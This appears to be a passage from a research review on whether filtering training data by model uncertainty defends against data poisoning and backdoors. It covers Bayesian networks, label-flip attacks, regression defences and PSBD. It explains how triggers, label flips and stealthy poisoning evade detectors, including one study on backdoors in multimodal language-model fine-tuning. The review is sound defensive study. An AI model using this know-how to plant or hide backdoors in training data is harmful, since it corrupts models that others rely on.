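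Feng and colleagues' conclusion that all the methods fail is a little too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo and the closest of the four methods to exact Bayesian inference. It stayed above 50% on MNIST, but fell to 48% and 41% against the same two attacks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. It is also practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights, which rules it out for most defenders.

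Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) extended the criticism by attacking the entropy itself. Small changes to MNIST digits raised their entropy so much that the network could barely tell digits from unfamiliar images. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs and includes Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack in its tests. It treats robustness as something to train for rather than an inherent property of Bayesian networks.

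These results only partly apply to poisoning. A test-time attacker can adjust an input until a particular trained model is confident about it. Most poisoning attacks don't tune their examples against the scoring model in this way, which should make poison easier to detect. But a model attacked at test time has never seen the adversarial input, whereas the scoring model has normally trained on the poison and its labels, which may make the poison harder to detect.

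### A direct test on backdoored images

*Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues at Intel Labs, tested uncertainty on backdoored data in 2019. They added a four-pixel pattern to MNIST digits and a 4 × 4 square to CIFAR-10 images, and changed the label of each altered image to the next class. Backdoored examples made up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the training data. They trained a Bayesian neural network, with a normal distribution for each weight, on the poisoned set. For each input, they drew 40 sets of weights and calculated the mutual information score from the 40 predictions.

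They reported the results as AUROC and as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). For AUPR, the examples to be found are called positives. Precision is the share of selected examples that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that are selected. Moving the cutoff down the ranking traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. In a random ranking, precision equals the share of positives in the data at every cutoff, so AUPR depends on how common positives are, while AUROC is always 50%.

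| Poisoned share | Clean share | CIFAR-10 AUPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | MNIST AUPR | MNIST AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 92.2% | 58.6% | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 86.2% | 69.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 71.0% | 53.0% | 72.9% | 61.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.9% | 50.3% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 49.2% | 50.1% | 46.5% | 51.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the AUPR is always within about two points of the percentage of training examples that are clean. A random ranking would score almost the same if clean examples were the positive class and the evaluation set had the same mix of clean and poisoned examples as the training set. Subedar and colleagues state neither the positive class nor the evaluation mix, and they do not make this comparison, which is inferred from their tables.

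The positives were almost certainly the clean examples, which means the 92% AUPR is close to chance. If poisoned examples were the positives and made up 10% of the data, a ranking with an AUROC of 58.6% could not have an AUPR above about 62%. For the AUPR to reach 92% at that AUROC, the positives must make up at least about 85% of the evaluated examples. The AUROC also shows only a slight signal at 10% poison and none at 40% or 50%.

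The results are different on MNIST at the lower poison rates. At 10% poison, the Bayesian network detected poisoned examples with an AUROC of 83%. Its 40 sampled predictions don't explain this, since an ordinary network reached 83.6% at the same rate and also did better at every other rate. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network did better at only two of the five rates.

The AUPR comparison doesn't seem valid, though the paper concludes from it that the Bayesian network clearly beats the ordinary one. The paper reports an AUPR of 40.6% for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 at 10% poison, but if 90% of the examples are positive, even the worst possible ranking scores 74%. The two networks' figures can't have come from the same mix of clean and poisoned examples with the same positive class.

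Subedar and colleagues attribute the decline to the network learning the distribution of the poisoned data as well as that of the clean data. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. With 10% poison, the Bayesian network gave the attacker's label to 88.3% of backdoored CIFAR-10 images and the correct label to 89.5% of clean ones. They suggest that a Bayesian network would need to train on clean held-out data to detect the attack.

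Another of their methods modelled the outputs of the network's internal layers on verified clean images and flagged inputs that fitted this model badly. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 85% and 96%. This result does little to support uncertainty filtering, which is supposed to work without verified data.

Subedar and colleagues tested detection but did not delete the uncertain examples and retrain, so the experiment does not show how filtering would have affected attack success. Their poisoning rates were also far higher than most backdoors need. Detection improved as poison became rarer, as the argument from disagreement predicts, and it might have improved further at 1%. Later research on backdoors mostly suggests that poisoned examples are less uncertain than clean ones, and *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* bases its defence on that premise.

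### Wrong labels

Flipped labels need separate treatment because their inputs are ordinary and uncertainty scores don't depend on the given label. A keep-low filter therefore tends to keep flipped examples for which the model confidently predicts a different label, and these may often be the most damaging. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) expects an aggressive attacker to flip points far from the decision boundary (where the classifier switches from one class to the other) because these flips have the greatest impact. A classifier is normally surest about points far from the boundary. The paper's defence does use labels, giving each example the label shared by its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree.

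Wrong labels can still raise uncertainty by contradicting the labels of similar examples. Suppose that a share f of a group of nearly identical frogs carries the label "truck", and that the model can't tell the pictures apart. It must give them all the same probability of "truck", q, and its average loss on the group is

**−(1 − f) log(1 − q) − f log q**

This is lowest at q = f. With 3% of the labels flipped, the entropy is 0.13, and with 20% it is 0.50. Every well-fitted model should predict the same q, so the conflicting labels raise the entropy while the mutual information stays near zero.

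The correctly labelled frogs in the group have the same entropy as the mislabelled ones, so the filter can't tell them apart. If the group has 100 pictures and 20 wrong labels, discarding it removes 20 poisoned examples and 80 good ones. This is still better than deleting examples at random if only 5% of the whole dataset is poisoned. An attacker who spreads the wrong labels thinly across the dataset would leave no group with unusually high entropy.

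A large network can also tell the pictures apart and memorise each label separately. It then confidently predicts "truck" for the picture with the flipped label, so both entropy and loss are low. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports this problem for a loss-based filter, since poisoned text also has low loss after long training.

Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, avoids memorisation by scoring each example with a model that did not train on it. Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, combined it with dropout and entropy. Their version of confident learning works as follows:

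1. Split the training set into four parts and predict each part with a network trained on the other three.
2. For each class, average the probability that the networks give to that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example labelled "truck" as a likely frog if its probability of "frog" reaches the threshold for frogs. The counts give an estimate of how many examples of each class carry each wrong label.
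4. For each pair of classes, remove the estimated number of errors, starting with the examples where the probability of the suspected true class exceeds that of the given label by the most.

Jakubik and colleagues replaced the single prediction with the average of five dropout passes. In one variant, they also counted an example in the third step only if its entropy was no higher than the average for its class, so only low-entropy predictions could overrule a label. A keep-low filter would instead keep an example because its entropy is low.

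The experiments used four image datasets with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, usually to a similar class, such as cat to dog. On CIFAR-10 with 5% errors, ordinary confident learning found 92.0% of the errors (recall), but only 33.7% of the examples it flagged were errors (precision). The entropy variant had 86.0% recall and 55.7% precision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 49.3% to 61.2% with dropout alone and to 67.6% with the entropy condition. According to the paper, adding entropy consistently improved performance, but on MNIST the average F1 score fell from 95.2% to 94.0%.

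Deleting the flagged examples and retraining gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Labels flipped | No cleaning | Confident learning | With dropout and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 76.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Every cleaning method lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each. With 5% errors, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.4% after ordinary confident learning and to 57.7% after the entropy variant. The two methods deleted 31,669 and 23,174 of the 100,000 images, respectively, though only 5,000 contained errors.

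The gain on CIFAR-10 came from deleting fewer correctly labelled examples. With 2,500 wrong labels in the data, ordinary confident learning left about 200 of them and deleted about 4,500 correct ones. The entropy variant left about 350 and deleted about 1,700. That is a good trade for accidental errors, but it could be a bad one against a backdoor, because a few hundred surviving poisoned examples may be enough to implant it.

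### Labels that an attacker chose to flip

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested label checks against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only the labels of training images. The attacker trains models on a conventionally backdoored dataset and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way, and flips the labels that the search changes most. On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,500 labels, or 3%, made a network classify 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer. When the attack aimed to have dogs classified as cats, its success rate was 94.7%.

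The poisoned model's loss was a weak guide to which labels had been flipped, even though loss takes the label into account. Its AUROC was 89% for trucks and deer and 76% for dogs and cats. Catching 90% of the flips would have meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images in the first case and 29,393 in the second. This would have cut the poisoning rate from 3% to about 0.4% and 0.8%, respectively, but removed up to three fifths of the data.

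Confident learning did better on detection, but the attack still often succeeded after filtering. Dey and Islam ran it on features from DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the suspect labels, deleted 5% to 6% of the data and retrained. Attack success was still 51% for trucks and deer and 67% for dogs and cats. A simpler check, which compares each image's features with the average for its class, reduced attack success to 0.2% for trucks and deer and 26% for dogs and cats after deleting the same number of images. For dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC (95.9% against 95.1%), so a defender who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse defence.

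Training on the flipped labels also makes them harder to detect. A check that counts how many of an image's neighbours carry a different label had an AUROC of 55% for dogs and cats when it used the poisoned network's own features. It reached 97% with DINOv2 features, and over 99% with features from the same kind of network trained on clean labels. These results strongly support Subedar and colleagues' explanation, and they come from a different attack and detection method.

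Better features alone may not be enough to make an uncertainty filter work. Dey and Islam tested no uncertainty scores, and the improvement did not extend to methods that, like uncertainty scores, ignore labels. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of examples inside each class. Its AUROC fell from 90% on the poisoned network's features to 12% on DINOv2's, even when it was given the class to search.

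The stealthiest label flips may be easier for an uncertainty filter to catch than the blatant ones. Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel without most of their neighbours having a different label. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats this way, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. A dog picture whose neighbours are mostly cats is probably ambiguous, with high entropy, so a keep-low filter has a fair chance of discarding it. The filter is most likely to keep clear pictures with absurd labels, which are the flips that a check against the neighbours finds most easily.

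### Filtering and retraining

No published study appears to have run the complete keep-low filter, including the retraining, on deliberately poisoned classification data. The closest studies deal with accidental noise. *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes the same procedure as a way to reduce label noise. According to the paper, the right fraction to discard depends heavily on how common the noise is, how complex the problem is and how much the model can learn.

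*Exploring Aleatoric Uncertainty in Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2024) reports that discarding the most uncertain 5% or 10% of training examples improved object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. Dropping examples by uncertainty also beat dropping them at random on every measure. This shows that a keep-low filter can help more than the loss of data hurts when the bad examples are hard to make out. Accidental labelling errors often fall on such examples, because people tend to mislabel blurred or half-hidden objects, but an attacker can choose clear pictures.

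## How does the filter work when the model predicts a number?

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose, instead of choosing a class. Poisoning one can do harm. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. For one type of model, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 139% at a poisoning rate of 20%, and 75% at a rate of 8%.

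Researchers have run the whole procedure, from scoring to retraining, on deliberately poisoned data for regression, but not for classification. The filter they tested, BayesClean, uses predictive variance but doesn't rank examples by it. Ranking by variance alone would miss false targets because of how the variance is calculated.

### Where the variance comes from

Linear regression predicts a target y as a weighted sum of the d numbers in an input x, written wᵀx. The Bayesian version, as the textbook chapter *Regression* sets it out, starts from two assumptions. The first is that y = wᵀx + ε, where the noise ε follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The second is the prior, a guess about the weights before any data arrive: each weight follows a bell curve around zero with variance τ². Given the training inputs X (one row for each example) and their targets **y**, the posterior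 for the weights is also a bell curve. Its covariance S and mean m are

**S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹  and  m = S Xᵀy/σ²**

where I is the identity matrix. For an input x, the model then predicts a mean of mᵀx with variance

**v(x) = σ² + xᵀSx**

The σ² term is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and xᵀSx is the epistemic part, which grows with the size of the input and shrinks with more training examples.

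The targets appear in the formula for m but not in the formula for S. If the defender fixes σ² and τ² in advance, a training example's target doesn't affect the variance of any prediction, including the prediction for that example.

Suppose five examples have x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with correct targets 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The attacker changes the first target from 2 to 20. The defender sets σ² to 1 and uses a prior so wide that it has practically no effect, so S is 1/55. The last two columns give each target's distance from the prediction in standard deviations.

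| x | Target | Prediction | Variance (σ² = 1) | Distance (σ² = 1) | Distance (σ² learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 (false) | 2.33 | 1.02 | 17.5 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.65 | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.98 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.31 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.64 | 1.45 | 1.36 | 0.15 |

The false example has the lowest variance of the five. A keep-low filter would discard x = 5 first, although its target is correct.

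Such a filter removes only examples with unusual inputs, and only while those inputs are rare. With σ² fixed, adding an example never raises the predictive variance. If the attacker adds twenty more examples at x = 5, the variance there drops from 1.45 to 1.05, whatever their targets.

### How BayesClean works

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, bring the target back in by measuring how far it lies from the prediction:

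1. Fit a Bayesian linear regression to the whole suspect training set. Learn σ² and τ² from the same data, by alternating between estimating the weights and re-estimating these two variances.
2. For each training example, calculate the predictive mean μ and the predictive standard deviation s, the square root of v(x).
3. Accept the example if its target lies within c₁ standard deviations of μ, mark it as suspect if it lies between c₁ and c₂, and reject it if it lies further out.
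4. Train the final model on the examples that remain.

The filter measures how far an example's label is from the model's prediction, relative to the uncertainty of that prediction. For a given error, an example is more likely to pass if the prediction is more uncertain, which is the opposite of how a filter that keeps low-uncertainty examples works. The defender doesn't need verified data or have to decide in advance what fraction of the data to discard.

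The learned noise variance is roughly the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the difference between the number of examples and the number of weights that the data determine. In the example this is 318.1/4 = 79.5, far above the assumed value of 1. This calculation leaves the prior wide, whereas BayesClean would also learn τ². The false target is then only 1.96 standard deviations from its prediction instead of 17.5, but the genuine targets are all within 0.15.

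In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set c₁ to 0.5 and c₂ to 1.5 on every dataset. They deleted the suspect examples as well as the rejected ones, so the effective cutoff was half a standard deviation. In the table, this cutoff removes only the false example if the model learns σ², but it would remove all five if σ² were fixed at 1.

A cutoff of half a standard deviation is severe. If the errors follow a bell curve and the model has estimated their spread correctly, about 62% of them exceed the cutoff, so BayesClean with these settings would discard about that share of a clean dataset. The filter can remove this much even though it has no preset fraction to discard.

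Where the attacker puts the false target also matters. Suppose the attacker leaves x = 1 alone and adds the same 18 units to the target at x = 5, making it 28. An example at the edge of the data pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its own error shrinks and its neighbours' errors grow. The poisoned example's distance is now 1.22, so the filter marks it as suspect instead of rejecting it. The genuine examples at x = 3 and x = 4 become suspect too, at 0.68 and 0.87. Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the allowed range.

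As printed, the rule accepts an example if |y| ≤ |μ + c₁s|, which is a band around the prediction only when μ is zero. For μ = −10 and s = 2, it would reject a target of exactly −10. The paper's description and drawings show a band around the mean, so the formula probably contains a notation error.

### The rival defences

The best-known defence for regression is TRIM, introduced by Jagielski and colleagues. It fits a model to a random subset the size of the clean data, picks the same number of examples with the smallest errors under that model, refits on those, and repeats until the loss stops changing. With up to 20% poison, its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. However, TRIM requires the number of poisoned examples as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports that underestimating this number leaves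 poison in, overestimating it removes useful data, and both raise the test error.

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) filter examples by their gradients instead of their errors, because poisoned examples that act together often have lower loss than genuine ones once the model has trained on them. Their method, SEVER, trains a model, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, removes examples whose gradients lie far out along it, and repeats. On a drug-design dataset with 10% corruption, SEVER's test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for simpler defences and 1.23 with no corruption.

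*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes Proda, which draws enough small random groups of examples that at least one is almost certainly free of poison. If 20% of the examples are poisoned and each group has five examples, 29 groups give a 99.999% chance that at least one is clean. Proda fits a line to each group, refits it to the examples closest to that line, and keeps the fit with the lowest error.

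*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) describes DUTI, a method that needs a small set of verified examples. DUTI searches for the smallest change to the training targets that would make the retrained model agree with the verified examples, then flags the training examples whose targets had to change.

### Attacks that limit their own visibility

Earlier attacks on regression simply maximised the damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the attacker trade damage against the risk of detection by choosing poisoned examples that maximise

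**α × damage − (1 − α) × risk**

Damage is the poisoned model's error on held-out data. To measure the risk, the line that fits the clean data is shifted up and down by one standard deviation of the clean errors. The risk is the poisoned examples' average squared distance from one shifted line multiplied by their average squared distance from the other, so it is zero if the whole batch lies on either line. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, while at α = 0.1 the risk dominates and draws the poison towards the shifted lines, where many genuine examples also lie.

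The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and poisons up to 45% of the training set. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely considered more than 20%. The justification for the higher rate is that training data often come from sensors, and many sensors share a supplier and a vulnerability, so compromising another thousand takes little extra effort.

### What the experiments found

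The tests used four datasets: interest rates on loans (3,361 training examples), heart disease (1,599), house prices in Boston (253) and the energy use of appliances (9,868). Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset. They report the percentage by which a defence lowers the test error relative to no defence, so a negative value means the defence raised the error.

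For linear models, TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poisoning rates but did worse as the rate rose. BayesClean was competitive with them at low rates and beat most of them once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker limited the risk of detection. Its benefit was steadier and sometimes grew with the poisoning rate. DUTI also performed well, except on the Boston data, where it had only eight verified examples.

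Most of the older defences made the model worse than no defence at all when the attack was at its stealthiest. Even at α = 1, some helped only while less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and did harm above that. Defences have also backfired in other studies. Jagielski and colleagues found that in one test, Huber regression, a standard method that gives large errors less weight, had more than three times the error of an undefended model. In *Securing AI-Driven Systems for Environmental Sustainability in IoT Applications*, Alsalem (2026) tried a filter that rejects air-pollution readings with implausible values, which raised the forecasting error by up to about 104% because it threw away genuine extremes.

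In a synthetic example, the clean points follow y = 0.8x plus noise, and TRIM is given the exact number of poisoned points. TRIM works when 20% of the points are poisoned, but from about 24% it starts to miss some of the poisoned ones. BayesClean still filters them out at 30%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe TRIM misses them because the fitted line moves so far towards the poisoned points that the clean points have the larger errors.

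The same thing should eventually happen to BayesClean, which also fits its line to the poisoned data. Its uncertainty estimate can do little to prevent this on these datasets. Averaged over the training examples, the part of the variance that depends on the input is at most d/n of the noise variance, where n is the number of examples. That is about 5% for the Boston data, which have 13 input features, and less than 3% for the other three datasets. The standard deviation s is therefore nearly the same for most examples, so BayesClean ranks them almost exactly by the size of their errors.

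BayesClean's advantage over TRIM at high poisoning rates probably comes more from how much data it discards than from its use of uncertainty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the rival defences to reject 40% of the data at every poisoning rate. When 45% is poisoned, even a perfect ranking would leave 5 poisoned examples in every 60 kept. BayesClean had no fixed limit on how much it could reject. They conclude that model uncertainty is important for mitigating poisoning in regression, but to support that they would need to compare BayesClean with a filter that applies the same threshold to prediction error alone.

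Proda was also at a disadvantage because its groups were too small. Wen and colleagues require each group to have at least one more example than there are input features, because fewer examples can't determine a line. The comparison used groups of five to save computing time, although the datasets had 13 to 88 features. The loan data would have needed groups of 89, which was not feasible anyway, because with 20% of the data poisoned it would take about five billion groups to be as sure of getting a clean one.

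Results were weaker for neural networks, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested only on the loan and heart disease data. The attacks did more damage to them than to linear models, and the defences often had negative effects. BayesClean was competitive in most cases and did best against stealthy attacks at high poisoning rates. But it scored the examples with a linear model, and the network trained on those that remained. If the true relationship is curved, a linear model makes large errors where the curve bends, so the filter may delete the examples the network needs to learn the curve.

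### Does the poison widen the band?

BayesClean learns the noise level from poisoned data, so false targets raise σ² and widen the band of accepted values. An attacker could in principle poison enough examples for the false targets to fall within the band. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the band widening as poison rises from 2% to 10% and 18%, but they treat this as the motivation for the defence rather than a weakness. Their results give this view some support, since the defence's benefit persisted at high poisoning rates.

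A simplified case makes it possible to check how far the widening goes. Suppose the model fits one constant to all the targets. Clean targets have a standard deviation of 1 around the true value, and a share p of the examples carry a false target that is k too high. The fitted constant then rises by pk, and the learned variance is (1 − p)(1 + pk²). The false targets pass a cut at c standard deviations if

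**k ≤ c / √(1 − p(1 + c²))**

This gives the largest k that escapes each of BayesClean's two cuts:

| Poisoning rate | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 2.54 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 9.49 |
| 45% | 0.76 | no limit |

The objection holds for the outer cut. A defender who deleted only the rejected examples would have no defence against any false target, however extreme, once poison passed 31% of the data. The inner cut, however, barely moves. The stealthy attacks move the poison towards k = 1, which falls between the two columns, so BayesClean's effectiveness against them probably comes from deleting the suspect examples. An attacker who knew about the inner cut could move the poison closer, but each example would then do less damage.

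Removing the poison doesn't necessarily undo the damage, though. With p = 30% and k = 1, the fitted constant is 0.30 too high. The inner cut removes every poisoned example and 65% of the clean ones. But the band is centred on the poisoned prediction, so the clean examples that remain are those close to it, and their average is still 0.28 too high. Against a cruder attack, with 20% poison at k = 5, the error falls from 1.0 to 0.68.

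## Why are backdoored examples often the ones the model is surest of?

A backdoor trigger is usually one of the easiest patterns in the training set to learn. A BadNets trigger is the same few pixels in the same corner, always with the same label, so thousands of poisoned examples push the network's weights in much the same direction. By contrast, the 5,000 frog images in CIFAR-10 differ in colour, pose and background, and no small group of pixels identifies them all, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

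Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate rose faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. This held for both BadNets and SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class. After ten epochs, the attack success rate averaged 99.9% over five attacks, while clean accuracy was 73.7%.

A backdoor that works on nearly every image also has to produce confident predictions on most of them. Suppose the trigger adds 8 to the network's raw output for "truck", before softmax. A frog adds some amount b to the output for "frog", and the other eight classes get zero. The probability of "truck" is then

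**e⁸ / (e⁸ + eᵇ + 8)**

This is 99.5% for a blurred frog with b = 2, 95% at b = 5, and still 73% for a very clear frog with b = 7. A trigger strong enough to change the prediction on the clearest frogs outweighs the frog features in typical images by a wide margin, so the model's predictions on most triggered images have low entropy.

The model's greater certainty about backdoored examples may not last until the end of training. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that a network trained on data with 10% BadNets poison was about equally certain of backdoored and clean examples by the end. The paper attributes this to the network still encoding the original picture along with the trigger. Certainty measured early in training may therefore reveal more about the poison than certainty measured at the end.

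A related effect appears in models that process both images and text. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the entropy of the model's attention, meaning how widely the model spreads its weight over the parts of an input. Clean examples had high attention entropy, while poisoned examples clustered at the low end because attention concentrated on the trigger. Attention entropy differs from predictive entropy, but the result fits the same account of how a trigger works.

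### Shortcuts and disagreement

A trigger is a kind of shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with that label. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) studied how shortcuts affect uncertainty. They grouped the MNIST digits from 1 to 9 into three classes and gave each class its own colour, either by tinting the whole image or by adding a single coloured pixel. They then trained ensembles of three networks and tested them on zeros without the added colour, which belong to none of the classes.

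When at least 95% of the training images had the tint, each network was almost certain about most zeros, but different networks predicted different classes, so the mutual information was close to its maximum. Without a shortcut, the networks' disagreement and their individual uncertainty both varied widely from one zero to the next. The single pixel had a weaker effect, and when every training image contained it, the networks began to agree again later in training.

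These results don't support a keep-low filter, because the networks disagreed strongly about images that lacked the shortcut, and poisoned training examples contain it. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the networks need not disagree if they all learn the same shortcut. They will probably all learn a trigger that appears in thousands of training images with one label, so the poisoned examples should have low mutual information as well as low entropy.

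### What this does to a keep-low filter

If the model is most confident about the poisoned examples, a keep-low filter concentrates them. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and ranked the images by an entropy score. The most uncertain 54.5% of images included essentially no poisoned ones. A keep-low filter that discarded them would leave about 2,500 poisoned images among about 22,700, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 11%.

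A filter that removes uncertain examples would also discard the clean examples that are most useful for training. A network learns little from images it already classifies confidently, so methods that shrink a training set often keep the uncertain ones.

The figure of 11% comes from a score designed to separate the poison as far as possible. Simpler scores give a less uniform picture.

### Monte Carlo dropout on seven attacks

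In a pilot study for *PSBD*, Wei Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. With the model from each epoch, they computed an ordinary uncertainty score, the standard deviation of the top class's probability over several passes with dropout on. They scored the training images and 2,500 clean test images that the network had never seen. They expected uncertainty to be highest for the test images, lower for the clean training images, and much lower still for the backdoored images.

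The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1%. The last column compares the average uncertainty of backdoored training images with that of clean ones.

| Attack | How it works | Backdoored images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch in one corner | Much less uncertain |
| Blend | A faint picture laid over the whole image | Less uncertain |
| TrojanNN | A patch optimised to activate chosen units | Less uncertain |
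| Label-Consistent | A clean-label attack with adversarial noise and a trigger | Less uncertain |
| ISSBA | Invisible noise that differs for each image | Less uncertain |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the whole image | Sometimes equally or more uncertain |
| Adaptive-Blend | A Blend trigger with decoys | Slightly more uncertain |

The two exceptions both use decoys, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. WaNet added two decoys for every poisoned image, and Adaptive-Blend added one. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the network has to learn a finer distinction, which makes the trigger much harder to learn.

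WaNet still succeeded on 95.5% of triggered test images and Adaptive-Blend on 87.1%, so an attack can work well without the model being unusually certain of the poisoned training examples. A filter that keeps low-uncertainty examples would still gain little, because the poisoned images were mixed in with the clean ones or were only slightly more uncertain on average.

Wei Li and colleagues tried to widen the gap in uncertainty between clean and backdoored training images by tripling the pixel values before the dropout passes. They hoped this would disrupt an image's ordinary content more than it disrupted the trigger. Tripling the values made the model more uncertain about clean images in most cases, but the gap shrank under WaNet. Under Label-Consistent and Adaptive-Blend, the model was only slightly less uncertain about backdoored images than about clean ones.

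### From spread to loss of confidence

In the same experiments, a better signal was whether dropout changed the network's prediction. With enough dropout, the network changed its prediction for about 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and under most attacks nearly all of these predictions moved to the attacker's target class. Predictions for backdoored images hardly changed.

The paper attributes this to "neuron bias". Dropout removes much of the detail that identifies a clean image, so the prediction shifts to the network's default class, which training on the trigger has made the target class. A backdoored image is already predicted as the target class, so its prediction doesn't change. As evidence, the paper reports that the internal features of an image and its triggered copy become nearly identical under dropout. This is suggestive, but the explanation fits less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where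 clean images mostly shifted to classes other than the attacker's.

The PSBD score measures how much confidence the original prediction loses:

**PSU(x) = q_c(x) − (1/k) Σᵢ q_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x)**

Here c is the class the network predicts without dropout, q_c(x) is the probability it assigns to c, and q_c⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the probability of the same class in the i-th of k dropout passes. The abstract describes prediction shift uncertainty (PSU) as a variance, but the formula is a difference between two levels of confidence.

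Suppose a model gives a clean image of a frog a probability of 0.99 for "frog" without dropout, and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04 in three dropout passes. It gives a backdoored image 0.99 for "truck" without dropout, and 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 with it. The standard deviation over the three dropout passes is 0.008 for both images, so the pilot study's score doesn't distinguish them. The PSU is 0.95 for the frog and 0.01 for the backdoored image.

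The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Choose the dropout rate with the help of clean images that the network has not seen. Predictions for about 80% of these should change, and the difference between this share and the share for the whole training set should be as large as possible.
3. Calculate the PSU of every training image and every extra clean image, using a model from late in training.
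4. Flag the training images whose PSU is below the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores.

The extra images PSBD uses need no labels, but they must be clean. This is a disadvantage compared with a pure uncertainty filter, which needs no verified data. In the experiments, the set of extra images was 5% the size of the training set.

The detection results below are for a poisoning rate of 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, which used 1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2% on Tiny-ImageNet. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

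| Attack | CIFAR-10: poison flagged | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | GTSRB: poison flagged | Tiny-ImageNet: poison flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 10.4% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 100% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| TrojanNN | 98.3% | 17.1% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| Label-Consistent | 99.2% | 13.0% | 94.4% | 83.9% |
| WaNet | 100% | 11.6% | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
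| Adaptive-Blend | 98.2% | 18.4% | 89.9% | 94.9% |

PSBD caught almost all the WaNet and Adaptive-Blend images on CIFAR-10, although the standard deviation did not separate them from clean images. STRIP, an older detector that mixes each image with clean ones and flags it if the resulting predictions have low entropy, caught 5% of the WaNet images and 1.4% of the Adaptive-Blend images.

Neuron bias may also explain some of the false alarms. The model already predicts the target class for genuine images of that class, and dropout shifts predictions towards the same class, so its confidence in them should fall little. These images make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10.

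PSBD flags examples with low scores, and its average AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet was 96.7%. With the same scores, a filter that kept those examples and flagged the high-scoring ones would have an AUROC of 3.3%.

The poisoned images that PSBD misses could matter, but the paper measures detection and doesn't retrain networks on the images that remain. When Wei Li and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5%, PSBD caught 89.9% of the Blend-poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which leaves about 250 in the training set.

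### Two forerunners that used entropy

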